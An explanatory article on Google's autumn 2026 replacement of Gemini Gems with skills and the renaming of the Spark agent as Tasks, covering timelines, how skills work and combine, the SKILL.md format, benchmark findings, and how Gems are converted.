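# Google's replacement of Gemini Gems with Skills and of Spark with Tasks

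## Gems, Spark and what Google announced

In autumn 2026 Google began to replace Gems with skills in its Gemini app, and Spark became Tasks. Gems are versions of the chatbot that users set up with their own instructions, while skills are saved instructions that users can call up in any chat. Spark was an agent that carried out jobs for users. A new menu put skills next to the outside services that Gemini can use.

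The Gemini app is Google's AI assistant for the web, phones and computers. Users type or speak a question or request, called a prompt, and the app replies with text, images or other material. The replies come from AI models also called Gemini, and users can switch between models in a drop-down menu. The app had more than 900 million monthly users in May 2026, according to 9to5Google's *Gemini app rolling out ‘Neural Expressive’ redesign, 3.5 Flash, 24/7 Spark agent* (2026). Much of the app is free, but Google also sells subscriptions, including Google AI Pro and the more expensive Google AI Ultra, and subscribers often get new features first.

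### Saved instructions and agents

A chatbot composes each answer from the new prompt, the earlier messages in the chat, and anything else the app sends with them, such as a saved instruction. The user writes the instruction once, and the app sends it again whenever it applies. A request as short as "tidy this up" then reaches the model together with rules about length, tone and layout.

When someone asks the model to write a reminder about Friday's meeting without giving it further instructions, the model chooses the greeting, length and level of formality, and it may choose differently the next time. An instruction to stay under sixty words and sign off from the committee settles those choices in advance. The model still has the same abilities and gaps, and it can still overlook a rule, particularly in a long list. An instruction also does not supply facts that the model lacks, which is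 why Gems and skills also accept reference files.

An agent works through a job in several steps, using tools such as a mailbox, a calendar or a web browser, and chooses each step based on the result of the last. Google's *Meet Tasks in Gemini* contrasts standard chatbots, which "wait for a prompt", with an agent that takes action for the user across several apps. In one of its examples, the agent is told to go through the past week's email every Monday at 9 a.m., write a recap and a to-do list, and block out calendar time for concentrated work. A chatbot with no access to the user's accounts could summarise emails that the user pasted in and suggest a timetable, but it couldn't open the mailbox or make the calendar entries.

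Ordinary Gemini chats can also use other services, so the distinction between chat and agent is not sharp. Google's *Release Notes* (2026) says that from May 2026 the app could book a table through OpenTable or order groceries through Instacart. The agent differs mostly in that it can work longer on its own and carry out more steps. It can also start on a schedule, without a user present.

### How a Gem worked

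Google's *Get started with Gems in Gemini Apps* defines Gems as "customized versions of Gemini" for repetitive tasks or for expertise in a new area. Google previewed them at its 2024 I/O developer conference and released them on 28 August (Google, 2024). By mid-October they worked in every language the Gemini app supported.

Building a Gem took a few minutes and no programming. Google's *Use Gems in Gemini Apps* describes the steps. The user opened the Gem manager on the Gemini website, clicked "New Gem", gave it a name, wrote instructions and saved. Only the name was compulsory, but Google strongly recommended instructions, and a Gem without any would have differed little from the plain chatbot. Gemini could expand a few words into fuller instructions, and the user could try a prompt in a test box beside them and adjust the wording. The finished Gem also appeared in the mobile app and in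 the Gemini side panel of Google Workspace, the company's suite of office programs.

The optional third part was a set of reference files, under the heading "Knowledge". Google added this some time after the launch. At that point a Gem could hold up to ten files, mostly text documents and spreadsheets, according to 9to5Google's *Google says Gems are ‘one of the most used Gemini Advanced features’* (Gemini Advanced was the paid version of the app at the time). Users could add files from their own device or from Google Drive, the company's online storage. Google explains that Gemini used the most recent version of a Drive file, so an edit to the document carried over to the Gem. A file from the user's device was a copy, which the user had to replace by hand when it went out of date. To use Drive files, the user had to connect Workspace to Gemini and leave on the "Keep Activity" setting, under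 which Google stores a person's Gemini history.

Suppose a volunteer edits the monthly newsletter of a housing association. The volunteer creates a Gem named "Newsletter editor" and tells it to cut each item to 120 words, put the date and place in the first sentence, leave quotations alone, and list doubtful facts instead of correcting them. The volunteer then adds the association's style guide, as a Google Doc, and two back issues, as PDFs, under Knowledge. Each month the volunteer opens the Gem and pastes in the raw contributions. If the committee changes the style guide to require "7 pm" instead of "19:00", the Gem has the new rule the next time the volunteer uses it.

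People who did not want to write their own Gem could start from a premade one. The first batch included a writing editor and a coding partner, and in December 2024 Google added others for teams in areas such as sales, customer service and marketing (*Tackle repetitive tasks, extract deeper insights, and more*, 2024). Users could copy and alter most premade Gems. A year later, Google also applied the name to a different kind of tool. According to its release notes, experimental Gems from Google Labs, the company's testing arm, let people build small AI apps, such as one that turns leftovers into recipes.

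Google added Gem sharing in September 2025. Google's *You can now share your custom Gems in the Gemini app* compares it to sharing a file in Drive, with the owner deciding who could view the Gem and who could edit it. Google's *Share a Gem from Gemini Apps* adds that an owner could copy a link, which worked only for people who had access, or transfer the Gem to somebody else. Any reference files in a shared Gem had to be device or Drive files. For workplaces, Google (2025) suggested that a marketing lead might build a "Brand Persona" Gem, "trained on the company's unique brand voice", and give it to the whole department. "Trained" is loose wording, because the Gem, like any other, would have consisted of instructions and files used with the same underlying model.

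A Gem's instructions applied only in its own chats, so the user had to choose the Gem before typing a prompt. If the newsletter volunteer had used an ordinary chat to work out what the new recycling rules meant for residents, they had to copy the explanation into a chat with the Gem to apply the house style. Gems also did not work with Gemini Live, the app's spoken conversation mode.

Pathak (2026), in *Google just replaced Gemini Gems with Skills*, blames this separation for the end of Gems. Pathak argues that each Gem was a silo, and that people forgot about Gems because they had to find and open the right one before it could help. The article gives no usage figures to support this, and Google's own early description of Gems as one of the most used features of Gemini Advanced suggests otherwise. That description also came without figures, and it covered only paying subscribers in the first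 months. Google nevertheless gives a similar reason for the change. It writes that Skills work in the current chat "without having to switch tabs", and that a user can apply several at once.

Some users valued Gems as a separate space. In *The Skill Shift*, Keene (2026) writes that "A Gem is a place you go", whereas a skill is something the AI tool can use. Keene, who writes for teachers and also runs a company, at first thought the replacement made no sense from an educator's point of view, and accepted it only after considering that Google builds for productivity at work. A Gem gives a teacher somewhere with fixed rules to send a class, while a skill better suits an adult who is partway through a task in another window.

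### Spark

Google announced Spark at I/O on 19 May 2026 as a "24/7 personal AI agent". It ran on Google's computers, so it kept working after the user closed the app or shut the laptop (Android Authority, *Google announces Gemini Spark to quietly run your digital life for you*). It used Gemini 3.5 Flash, released the same day, and worked closely with Gmail, Google Docs and Google Slides. Google's examples were household and office chores: searching credit card statements for forgotten subscriptions, keeping track of a school's emails and deadlines, and turning messy meeting notes into a finished document. Purchases were to come later, with the user approving anything high-stakes. A group of testers got Spark first, followed by Ultra subscribers in the United States, who got a trial version. Users opened it from its own tab in the app's menu.

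Before Spark, Google released an experimental tool called Gemini Agent to Ultra subscribers in the United States in November 2025, according to its release notes. Gemini Agent could browse the web and use Gmail and Calendar, and it asked for confirmation before sending an email or buying anything. Spark added the ability to keep running in the background, and Google made it available to more subscribers over the summer. Releasebot's *Gemini Spark Updates & Release Notes* (2026), a third-party copy of Google's notices, lists a mid-July release to Ultra subscribers in most of the countries where the app operates, excluding the European Economic Area, Switzerland, the United Kingdom and Nigeria. It lists a release to Pro subscribers in the United States two days later.

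Skills started as a feature of Spark. On 17 July Google began letting users ask the agent for help setting up their first skill. For most of that summer, skills required a subscription that included Spark, while Gems were free. This price difference influenced the first reports that Gems might disappear.

### The announcements, and the leaks before them

Reporters had most of the story before Google announced it. Technology sites regularly take apart new versions of Google's apps and search the code for unreleased text and switched-off features. These findings are good evidence of what Google's developers have prepared but weaker evidence of what the company will do, and this case contains examples of both.

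On 10 August 2026 Android Authority's *Google could kill this useful and free Gemini feature* (2026) reported a hidden notice that gave 20 October as the end date for Gems and pointed users to Spark's skills. The headline criticised the replacement of a free feature with a paid one, though the article said Google might open skills to everybody first. The plan to retire Gems was real, but the details changed. In September Android Authority found a revised message in the Google app for Android that moved the end date to 17 November and promised to convert Gems automatically, instead of telling people to save them or recreate them as skills.

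The agent's new place in the app leaked in the same way. Around the beginning of September, Android Authority found two unreleased buttons for the Gemini home screen, "Chat" and "Assign". At the time, phone users had to open the sidebar to find Spark. Google kept the layout at release but dropped the word "Assign".

*Gemini app replacing Gems with skills in November* (Li, 2026) reported the change on 27 September. Google confirmed it on 30 September in a post on its blog, *Let skills in Gemini tackle your most repetitive tasks* (Tokuno, 2026), which said that skills "will be replacing gems".

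According to Google's release note of the same day, which Releasebot reproduces, Skills were arriving in ordinary Gemini chats worldwide, initially for users aged 18 and over. They would "soon replace Gems as the tool for tailoring instructions for specific tasks", and Google would convert existing Gems automatically when it withdrew them. The note gave no dates for this, but on its page about Tasks, Google says support for Gems will end in November for personal accounts and in 2027 for work and school accounts. Li (2026), in *Google details Gems to skills migration, including free access*, picked out the two changes that mattered most to users with free accounts: skills no longer required Spark, and users could call one by typing a slash in the main prompt box, without opening the Gem manager. Removing the Spark requirement addressed the August complaint about price.

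The release note of 30 September did not change Spark's name. That change became visible on the evening of 12 October, California time, when Li (2026), in *Gemini ‘Task’ redesign integrates Spark into the main chat app*, described "Chat" and "Task" buttons just above the prompt box. The redesign was live, not just found in the code. Inside the app, Google described it as a "new home for Spark", where people could start tasks at any time and keep track of them among their chats. The wording suggests a move more than a renaming, since Google still used the old name to explain the new button.

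A day later, in its release note of 13 October (again in Releasebot's copy), Google introduced "Customise", an entry in the left-hand menu where users can add skills and connect the app to more than 40 other apps and services. It was available to free and paying users on the web, on phones and in the desktop programs, although most of the connected apps worked only in English and only in the United States. Google also announced a new model in the note, Gemini 4 Argon, for Pro and Ultra subscribers. The note does not mention the end of Gems or a new name for Spark.

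A week later, on 20 October, the Brazilian site Google Discovery presented the changes as a single event. Fraga (2026), in *Google troca Gems por Skills e transforma o Spark em Tasks*, reported that Google was replacing Gems with Skills and renaming Spark as Tasks, with changes to customisation, automation and the conversion of accounts. The closest statement from Google is its note of 13 October, which covers only the menu, the skills in it and the connected apps. Releasebot's copy of the release notes has no entry between that day and 17 November. The dates that can be tied to Google's own text are therefore 30 September for the replacement of Gems and 13 October for the menu. The evidence for the move from Spark to Task is the in-app message that Li saw on 12 October.

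The agent's name changed over several weeks. In August, Google's instructions for it were still titled *Use Gemini Spark to manage your tasks and workflows in Gemini Apps*. By November, Google's help index listed "Manage your tasks and workflows in Gemini Apps", with no mention of Spark. The index also listed a page on the transition from Gems to skills and the old instructions for Gems, which people with work and school accounts still needed. The switch above the prompt box was labelled "Task" in October, but Google later described it as "Tasks". Google now uses "Tasks" for the agent and "task" for a single job that someone gives it. Google Tasks, the company's older to-do list app, is a separate product.

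The new name reached its widest audience on 17 November, when Woodward (2026) announced in *Put Gemini to work for you* that Tasks was now free in six countries.

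## How a skill is written, called and combined

A skill is a set of instructions for how Gemini should do a particular kind of job. The instructions can include which tools to use. Google distinguishes skills from the two other things a user can give the agent, which are tasks (what Gemini should do) and schedules (when it should do it).

### Writing a skill

The simplest way to make a skill is to ask for it in an ordinary chat. Google's sample request is "Create a skill that formats my weekly status reports". When Pathak asked for a skill that proofreads text, Gemini wrote one named "draft-proofreader", with instructions much more detailed than the request. Pathak wants a proofreader to point out mistakes and leave the corrections to the writer, because a model that fixes typos may introduce new errors. Gemini could easily get a preference like that wrong when it expands a short request,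 so it is worth reading the instructions before using the skill.

Users who want to control the wording can fill in a form on the Skills page in the settings. Pathak describes three fields: a name (with hyphens in place of spaces), a description, and the instructions. Google Cloud's *Create and manage skills* says that in Gemini Enterprise, a separate Google product for businesses, the assistant uses the description to decide whether a skill fits a prompt. The manual recommends including keywords that help the assistant do this. Google doesn't explain how the Gemini app uses its description field, but a specific description such as "House rules for emails and notices to residents" is probably safer than "Style".

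A user can also import a skill into the Gemini app by uploading a text file called skill.md, including one that somebody else wrote.

Google also offers ready-made skills, and its page on Tasks shows six. "Prep-for-meetings" puts together a brief from the user's calendar and other Workspace apps. "Match-my-writing-style" studies the user's writing in those apps and makes what Google calls a "custom voice card". "Invoice-maker" drafts invoices, "beauty-maven" plans make-up looks, "photo-to-cad" turns photographs into 3D design files, and "veganizer" makes recipes vegan. Users can pick some ready-made skills inside the app and download others as files to import.

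The app itself had a slightly different selection in October. The Japanese blogger 石井 (2026), in *Gemini「スキル」展開開始*, found five recommended skills there, each with a plus button to add it. Two were the skills for meetings and writing style. The other three helped users manage their work according to their energy, see different points of view, and come up with new ideas.

Like Gems, skills can have reference files. Users could add these only from their own devices until 16 November, when Google added Google Drive, Google Photos and Gemini Notebook as sources, according to HelenTech's *Gemini アプリの「スキル」、他のユーザーとの共有に対応* (2026). Gemini consults the files each time it runs the skill. *Google adds file attachments and sharing to Gemini Skills as Gems retire* (Siddiqui, 2026) reports a limit of 100 MB. Files suit material that would clutter the instructions, such as a price list or a full style guide.

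Google introduced sharing at the same time. A skill's owner can let other people view or edit it, though only on the website for now. According to HelenTech, recipients get an email and can look through the skill before adding it, which is a useful precaution because a skill can contain harmful instructions.

### Calling a skill, or leaving the choice to Gemini

Typing a slash in the prompt box lists the user's skills. To check an article, Pathak pastes in the draft and calls draft-proofreader with the slash. A skill can also work on material already in the chat. The @ sign, which Google uses in its own examples, calls skills too, but in the Gemini app it also calls connected apps such as Dropbox. In Gemini Enterprise, the slash opens a menu of only skills, while @ opens a general menu.

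Gemini can also apply a skill that the user hasn't called. 石井 explains that the app uses the prompt to determine which of the user's switched-on skills are relevant, and applies them in the background. If the newsletter volunteer asks for "a note to residents about Tuesday", Gemini may apply the housing association's house rules without being told to. It may also miss them, or apply them to a private message to a neighbour, so calling the skill by name is safer when the rules matter. Google says the agent in Tasks is designed to show which skills it used, so the user can at least check afterwards.

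Several skills can work together, either one after another or on the same piece of text. Pathak describes a chain in which one skill researches a subject, a second turns the findings into a digest in the user's own style, and a third emails the digest to colleagues. Google's help page gives an example of a travel-booking skill and a Gmail-writing skill used together to rebook a room and send a confirmation. These two are unlikely to conflict because they do separate jobs. Problems are more likely when two skills have instructions that apply to the same sentence.

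### Two skills on one email

For example, to tell residents about a water shut-off, the volunteer might call two skills in one prompt. The first, match-my-writing-style, uses patterns from the volunteer's old emails: short sentences, the news in the first line, plenty of contractions and the greeting "Hi all". The second, association-guidelines, which the volunteer wrote, requires the greeting "Dear residents", times in the form "7 pm", no contractions, and the committee's phone number at the end.

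Most of these rules are compatible. An email can put the news first, in short sentences, and still give the time as "7 pm" and end with a phone number. "The water will be off on Tuesday from 7 pm to 9 pm. Please fill a jug beforehand" satisfies both skills. But the greetings conflict, because the email can't sensibly open with both "Hi all" and "Dear residents". The skills also conflict on contractions such as "the water'll be off".

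Google's product page, its help page on the agent and its Gemini Enterprise manual give no rule for conflicts between skills, so the model has to settle them from the wording of the instructions and the prompt. It might follow the guidelines because the email goes to residents, or the personal style because the volunteer named that skill first. It might also mix the two, with a formal greeting above a chatty message. The same two skills could give a different result next month.

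Gemini CLI, Google's command-line tool for programmers, has a published rule for the narrower problem of several skills sharing a name. The tool prefers a skill stored with the current project to one from the user's personal folder, and either of those to one that came with an extension, according to *A Deep Dive into Agent Skills in Gemini CLI*, a developer's guide. The rule would not resolve a conflict between two differently named skills that ask for different greetings.

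The volunteer can supply the missing rule by adding a line to association-guidelines: "For messages to residents, follow these rules even where they differ from my personal style." The volunteer could also state the priority in the prompt, or get a draft in the personal style and then ask Gemini to correct it against the guidelines. The second pass makes the changes easy to see, though it may remove more of the personal style than necessary. Gemini can fail to follow a priority rule, as it can any other instruction, so someone should still read the email before it goes out.

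### Skills compared with Gems

The volunteer would not have had this problem with a Gem, because only one set of instructions applied in each Gem's chat. The main differences are these:

| | Gem | Skill |
|---|---|---|
| Where the instructions apply | In the Gem's own chats | In any chat or task that uses the skill |
| How the user starts it | Opens the Gem, then types | Calls it by name, or Gemini selects it |
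| Combining | One Gem for each chat | Several skills in one prompt |
| Canvas, Deep Research and Guided Learning | Available | Not available |

The features in the last row are a panel for editing documents and code, a tool for long research reports, and a tutoring mode. Siddiqui also lists file types that worked with Gems but don't work with skills, including audio, video and older Office documents.

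Pathak is right that Gems were silos, and adds that because current models can take in very long conversations, it makes sense to do several parts of a project in one chat and bring the saved instructions there. A skill for writing digests, for example, can use everything already established in that chat about the subject.

A long chat also has drawbacks, because the model receives the earlier messages along with the skill. If the volunteer has spent an hour joking with Gemini about the recycling rota, some of that tone may appear in the notice to residents. A new chat with a Gem contained only the Gem's instructions and files, whatever the app knew about the user, and the user's request. The user also knew that the instructions applied to every message. Google does not say whether a skill called once still applies to later messages in the same chat.

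The claim that people forgot their Gems is harder to assess because it rests on Pathak's own experience. Skills should be harder to forget, since the slash menu shows them where people type, and automatic selection can work even when a user has forgotten the skill. But unlike a Gem in the sidebar, automatic selection depends on Gemini choosing the skill at the right moment, and a user who has forgotten the skill is unlikely to notice when Gemini misses it.

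Users who liked a separate space can partly recreate it by opening a new chat and calling the skill in the first message. Gemini Enterprise has a menu option that starts a new chat with the chosen skill. The workaround gives the user a clean start, but it doesn't restore the tutoring mode or keep other skills out of the chat.

### Agent Skills and the SKILL.md file

The AI company Anthropic introduced Agent Skills for its Claude models in October 2025, before Google adopted the idea, and published the format that December as an open standard for other companies to use. According to *SkillBuffBench* (2026), every major agent harness (the software that gives a model tools and runs its steps) included skills of this kind by November 2026.

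An Agent Skill is a folder with a text file called SKILL.md in it. The file begins with a short block that contains the skill's name and description, and the instructions follow in ordinary language. The volunteer's guidelines could look like this:

```
---
name: association-guidelines
description: House rules for emails, notices and letters
  to residents. Use when drafting or editing any of these.
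---

1. Open with "Dear residents".
2. Write times as "7 pm".
3. Do not use contractions.
4. End with the committee's phone number.
```

The folder can also hold reference documents, templates and small programs. *Evaluating Skills, Not Just Agents* (2026) describes the programs as a way to handle steps that the agent "should not improvise", such as a calculation that must come out the same every time.

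The format is designed for loading on demand, which developers call progressive disclosure. At the start, the model sees only the name and description of each skill. If a skill seems relevant to the request, the agent loads its full instructions. It opens a reference document or runs a program only if the instructions call for it. *A Developer's Guide to Understanding Agent Skills* (2026) explains that giving the model long manuals at the start wastes processing and makes its reasoning worse.

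Suppose a user has 20 skills, each with a 40-word description, 1,200 words of instructions and a 5,000-word reference file. Loading everything would put 20 × 6,240 = 124,800 words in front of the model before it read the request. With loading on demand, the model starts with only the descriptions, which total 20 × 40 = 800 words. If it needs one skill, the total rises to 2,000 words. If that skill needs its reference file, the total rises to 7,000 words, which is less than 6 per cent of the full amount.

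The drawback is that the model has to choose based on 40 words. If the volunteer had described the guidelines as "Style", the agent would have had little reason to open the file and would not have seen the rule about greetings.

The Gemini app uses at least part of this format. It imports skill.md files, Google distributes some of its ready-made skills as such files, and the form on the Skills page asks for the same name, description and instructions. Google does not say whether the app stores all its skills this way, or whether it loads them on demand. Its documentation for other products is more specific. The Google Cloud manual says that skills in Gemini Enterprise follow the open standard and that the assistant loads supplementary material as needed. The Gemini CLI guide describes progressive disclosure in that tool.

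Google has not confirmed that the Gemini app also loads skills on demand. It is a reasonable guess, particularly since the app can select skills automatically, but Google's products differ in other respects. In Gemini Enterprise, for example, skills do not work with agents, while in the Gemini app they began as a feature of an agent.

### Whether skills improve an agent's work

Researchers usually test a skill by giving an agent the same job with and without it. *SkillsBench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) is one of the first large collections of such tests. Each task comes with instructions, a working environment, suitable skills and a fixed program that checks the result. The subjects include science, finance, software and office work. Version 1.1 has 87 tasks, according to *Evolve Where It Matters* (2026), which also warns against comparing scores across papers. An earlier study used 86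 tasks, but only 79 of them are in the current set, and the maintainers have since changed some of those.

*Shortening agent skills leaves LLM agent cost unchanged* (2026) gives detailed figures for one such comparison. Agents attempted 40 tasks three times under each of ten conditions, for a total of 1,200 runs. The five most relevant conditions came out as follows:

| Model and skill | Successful runs out of 120 | Success rate |
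|---|---|---|
| Small model, no skill | 32 | 26.7% |
| Small model, original skill | 51 | 42.5% |
| Small model, partial loading of the skill | 41 | 34.2% |
| Small model, skill rewritten in a structured form | 35 | 29.2% |
| Large model, original skill | 77 | 64.2% |

The original skill added almost 16 percentage points to the small model's success rate, but the agent still failed more often than it succeeded. With only 40 tasks, the uncertainty is large. The 95 per cent interval runs from about 16 to 38 per cent without the skill and from 31 to 54 per cent with it. The large model did best, at 64.2 per cent, but the results include no run of it without a skill, so they don't show how much the skill contributed.

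Tidying up a skill can make it less useful. Among the rewritten versions, the structured rewrite lost most of the benefit. Shortening the text by program did no harm, with a success rate of 44.2 per cent, but as the paper's title says, shorter skills did not make the agents cheaper to run. The invented example above saves text at the start of a job, but this may not reduce the final cost, since an agent also reads and writes a great deal as it works.

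*Demystifying Agent Skills* (2026) examined why skills help. In matched comparisons, skills did 6.06 points better than workflow memory, in which the agent reuses routines from earlier work. In 65.7 per cent of the cases the study classified, the skill helped by giving the agent a steady procedure to follow. It supplied missing facts in only 4.5 per cent. Skills failed when they relied on fragile assumptions or did not fit the situation, or when the agent did not adapt them enough. On this evidence, a skill is most useful for a job the model can already do but does differently each time, which is also how Google presents skills to its users.

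How much a skill helps also depends on the model. *A Framework for Evaluating Agentic Skills at Scale* (2026) tested 500 real skills on 1,000 tasks, with 19 combinations of agent and model. Some models followed the skills much more closely than others and gained more from them. The researchers generated the tasks from the skills' content, so the tasks are a good test of whether a model follows instructions but a weaker test of whether the skills would help with work that people bring themselves.

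Many skills are also not very good. *SkillCT* (2026) cites an earlier benchmark for software work, SWE-Skills-Bench, in which many public skills brought limited gains and unsuitable guidance could lower the success rate and raise the cost. Reading a skill may not reveal the problem. *Evaluating Skills, Not Just Agents* checked 145 skills from company and public collections, and 94.5 per cent passed a structural check while 86.2 per cent passed review by an AI model. The paper argues for also running skills with a live agent, because such checks treat the skill only as a document.

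Most of this research gives the agent the right skill. This fairly tests what happens when a user types a slash and the skill's name, but it doesn't test automatic selection, where even an excellent skill may do nothing because the agent never opens it. *What Does a Skill Actually Do?* (2026), a critical review of 35 studies of tools and skills, separates comparisons that switch a skill on from those that replace it or change what triggers it, since these measure different things.

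*Skill-Use* (2026) tested this directly. Its agents saw only skill names and short descriptions, as they would with loading on demand, and had to fetch the full instructions themselves. The benchmark has 79 real skills and 177 tasks, and scores whether the agent calls the relevant skill, follows the procedure and avoids forbidden operations. The best of the eight models scored only 0.613 overall. The study dates from August 2026, so it did not include models released that autumn, which may well do better.

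An agent that misses the right skill can still complete its task, however. *Demystifying Agent Skills* found that adding similar-looking skills made the right one harder to identify, but the agents' success on the tasks remained stable. Agents sometimes succeeded without the intended skill and sometimes failed with it. *SkillBuffBench* should eventually give a fuller answer by comparing agents with no skill, with a hand-picked skill, and with a whole library to choose from, each with and without memories of earlier work. The November 2026 version describes the design and the first tasks, which come from materials science and biology.

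Google has tested its own skill for agents that write programs using the Gemini models. Google's *Closing the knowledge gap with agent skills* explains that the skill describes the current models, gives sample code and points the agent to the latest documentation. According to Google's notes on the skill, agents using it produced correct code in 87 per cent of cases with Gemini 3 Flash and 96 per cent with Gemini 3 Pro. Google calls this an improvement in the notes but does not give the success rate without the skill there. This skill supplied facts the models lacked, because a model cannot know about changes made after its training.

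No published test appears to cover skills in the Gemini app. The studies used agents in test environments, mostly on jobs that a program or a list of criteria could score. It is much harder to score whether an email sounds like both the volunteer and the housing association.

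## How Gems are converted into skills, and when

On 17 November 2026 Google made Gems in personal accounts read-only, and it plans to remove them on 17 December. The Gems' instructions and most of their reference files go into draft skills. People with work and school accounts can keep creating and using Gems until at least March or June 2027.

### Dates for each type of account

| Account | Change on 17 November 2026 | End of Gems |
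|---|---|---|
| Personal (adults) | Gems become read-only | 17 December 2026 |
| Business and enterprise | Gems move to the Settings panel but work as before | 1 March 2027 or later |
| Education | Gems move to the Settings panel but work as before | 1 June 2027 or later |

The dates for personal accounts come from Siddiqui, who reported the change on the day it began. Schock (2026), in *Gems-Aus*, says the change applies only to adults for now, which fits Google's minimum age of 18 for skills. Owners can no longer edit a read-only Gem, but they should still be able to copy its instructions. Siddiqui doesn't say whether a read-only Gem still answers new prompts.

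Google published the dates for work and school accounts on 30 September. *Google maps out transition plan to replace Gemini Gems with Skills* (McNeal, 2026) lists them as fixed days, but *Google、「Gem」から「スキル」への移行スケジュールを公表* (HelenTech, 2026) describes them as the earliest possible ones. A notice to staff and students in the University of Michigan's *U-M Google Updates* also gives the date as "on or after June 1, 2027". *Gemini Skills rollout has hit a speed bump for some users* (Mehta, 2026) gives 1 March for schools too, but this is probably a mistake, because Google's schedule has a separate entry for education.

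### How the plan changed

The first version of the plan, in a notice that leaked in August, offered no conversion. The site Testing Catalog had found the notice in the Gemini web app. People would have had to save or recreate their Gems themselves before 20 October. Skills were still part of Spark, which Android Authority noted was unavailable in much of Europe. A free user in Berlin would have lost their Gems in October and could not have bought access to the replacement. *Google to terminate Gemini Gems service in October* (King of Computer Media, 2026) warned in a headline that users might be "forced to migrate to paid Skills".

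Android Authority's *Worried about losing Gemini Gems?* (2026) compared versions of the Google app for Android and found that Google had revised the text twice within about two weeks. The first revision only moved the date to 17 November. In the second, Google promised to convert Gems automatically on that day, but said users would not be able to create or edit them from 13 October.

At the end of September, Google announced in a Gem manager banner that it would start moving Gems to skills on 17 November. Gangwar (2026), in *Google is officially killing Gemini Gems*, could not tell from the banner whether people with free accounts would be able to use the converted skills. A day later, a new Google help page listed skills as available to everyone aged 18 or over with a personal account, and gave November 2026, March 2027 and June 2027 as the end dates for the three types of account (Gangwar,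 2026, *Gemini Skills are expanding to free accounts*). Gangwar's own free account still showed Gems and no skills that day, so Google had published the page before skills reached all free accounts.

The 13 October cut-off does not seem to have taken effect. If Gems became read-only on 17 November, as Siddiqui reports, people could still edit them until then. Users with personal accounts got five more weeks to edit their old Gems than stated in the September text, and another month to view them.

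There is good evidence that Google made Gems read-only in November as scheduled, but little that the conversion itself happened on time. Siddiqui and Schock both reported on 17 November that Gems had become read-only. HelenTech found that day that two of the new skill features, sharing and files from Google Drive, worked in the author's own personal and Workspace accounts, so the replacement was ready in at least those accounts. HelenTech did not report on a converted Gem, however. As of early December, detailed comparisons of a Gem with its draft skill are hard to find, and Google has yet to remove any Gems. It is sensible to keep a copy of an important Gem's instructions and files until the skill has done the same job properly at least once.

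### What carries over

Miranda (2026), in *Gemini cambia para siempre*, warned in September that not every Gem would be compatible with skills. Siddiqui's later list of what survives makes this more precise, although it leaves some items open:

| Part of the Gem | What happens to it | What the owner should do |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions and description | Carry over to a draft skill | Read and test the draft |
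| Files from a device | Carry over if skills support the type; skills hold 100 MB in total | Download the others before 17 December |
| Google Drive files | Skills accept them, so supported types should carry over | Check that other users can open them |
| Notebooks from Gemini Notebook | Skills accept them, but automatic transfer is unconfirmed | Add them again if they are missing |
| Sharing permissions | Carry over | Ask the other users to try the skill |
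| Premade Gems | Unclear | Look for a ready-made skill or write one |
| Old chats with the Gem | Unclear | Copy out anything important |
| Canvas, Deep Research, Guided Learning, and video and music generation | Do not work in skills yet | Use these tools in a chat without the skill |

The instructions are the safest part of the conversion, since a skill is mostly text, but the same text can have different effects as a skill. Suppose somebody has a Gem for practising French, with the instruction "Reply to every message in French and correct my mistakes". This was harmless in the Gem, where every message was practice. Gemini may select a skill by itself, however, so it could apply this one in an ordinary chat when the user pastes in a French menu and wants a translation. A narrower description, such as "Use only when I ask to practise French", should make this less likely.

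Google calls the converted versions drafts, which suggests it expects owners to check them before relying on them. Neither Siddiqui nor McNeal explains whether Gemini can use a draft before the owner approves it, so an owner whose converted skill seems to have no effect could check the Skills page before rewriting the instructions.

Reference files will cause more trouble, because skills do not accept audio, video, older Office documents, compressed archives or files from GitHub, a site where programmers store code. A choir member whose Gem contained recordings of each vocal part can't move them to a skill. An old .doc file should work once it is saved as a .docx file or a Google Doc. The 100 MB limit applies to all of a skill's files together, so if a Gem has several large PDFs, some may have to be removed.

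When Google announced the replacement, skills lacked two features that many Gems used: sharing, and adding files directly from Drive or Gemini Notebook (Google's research tool, formerly called NotebookLM). Google promised both on its help page and released them on 16 November, one day before it locked the old Gems. Anyone who rebuilt a Gem as a skill in October could add a Drive document only by uploading a copy. That copy is now worth replacing with the Drive file itself, which stays up to date as it did in Gems.

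Whether Google will convert premade Gems is less certain. If a user altered one, the altered version is the user's own Gem, and Google should convert it like any other. Google's ready-made skills are the obvious replacement for unaltered Gems, but those shown on its page about Tasks don't include a writing editor or a coding partner, which were both in the first batch of Gems. Users can ask Gemini to write a similar skill, though it may not behave the same way as the Gem.

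Old chats are also missing from Siddiqui's list. They have no obvious place in a skill, so even if Google keeps them in the user's history, the skill will not contain what the user explained in them. If the user of the French Gem told it in March that they already knew the past tense, they would need to add this to the instructions for the skill to take it into account.

Opal, the Google Labs experiment for building small AI apps, was also due to end in November 2026, but Google did not plan to convert its apps into skills. Owners can rewrite a simple app by hand. For example, an app that suggests recipes for leftovers needs little more than a paragraph of instructions. An app with its own buttons and screens has no equivalent skill, because skills consist of instructions and files.

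### A shared Gem with a Drive file

The housing association's "Newsletter editor" Gem has a style guide in Google Docs and two PDFs. Suppose the volunteer had shared it with the treasurer as a viewer and with a deputy editor as an editor.

According to Google's help page on sharing Gems, the old arrangement let the treasurer use the Gem and read its instructions and files. The deputy could also change the instructions and files, share the Gem with others and delete it. The style guide was a Google Doc with its own permissions, so when the volunteer shared the Gem, Google asked separately whether to share the guide and at what level. The deputy might therefore have been able to edit the Gem but only read the guide. Google then stored the shared Gem and its uploaded files in a new Drive folder.

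From 17 November, the volunteer and the deputy could no longer change the Gem. The style guide is an ordinary document in Drive, so the committee can still edit it.

The conversion should produce a draft skill with the Gem's instructions, the style guide, both PDFs and the two colleagues' permissions. The volunteer first needs to give it a specific description, such as "Edits contributions to the housing association's monthly newsletter". Otherwise Gemini might apply the skill to a grant application and shorten it under the rule that cuts each item to 120 words.

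The volunteer can then test the skill on an old contribution that gives a time as "19:00". If the edited item is under 120 words and gives the date and place in the first sentence, the instructions have carried over. If the time has changed to "7 pm", Gemini has probably also read the style guide, because that rule appears only there. If the item is the right length but still says "19:00", there may be a problem with the style guide file.

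The treasurer should run the same test from their own account. Siddiqui notes that sharing a skill does not give the recipient access to its Drive files, so the owner has to share those separately. The treasurer already had access to the style guide because of the Gem, and that permission is set on the document itself, so it should still work after the conversion. The risk is greater for someone who joins the newsletter next spring. If the volunteer shares the skill but forgets to share the style guide, the newcomer may get competent editing that ignores the house style, and may not notice.

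Siddiqui says that sharing permissions carry over, but doesn't say whether existing users of a Gem have to accept the converted skill, as people do when someone shares a new skill with them. The volunteer may have to message the treasurer and deputy to tell them to look for it.

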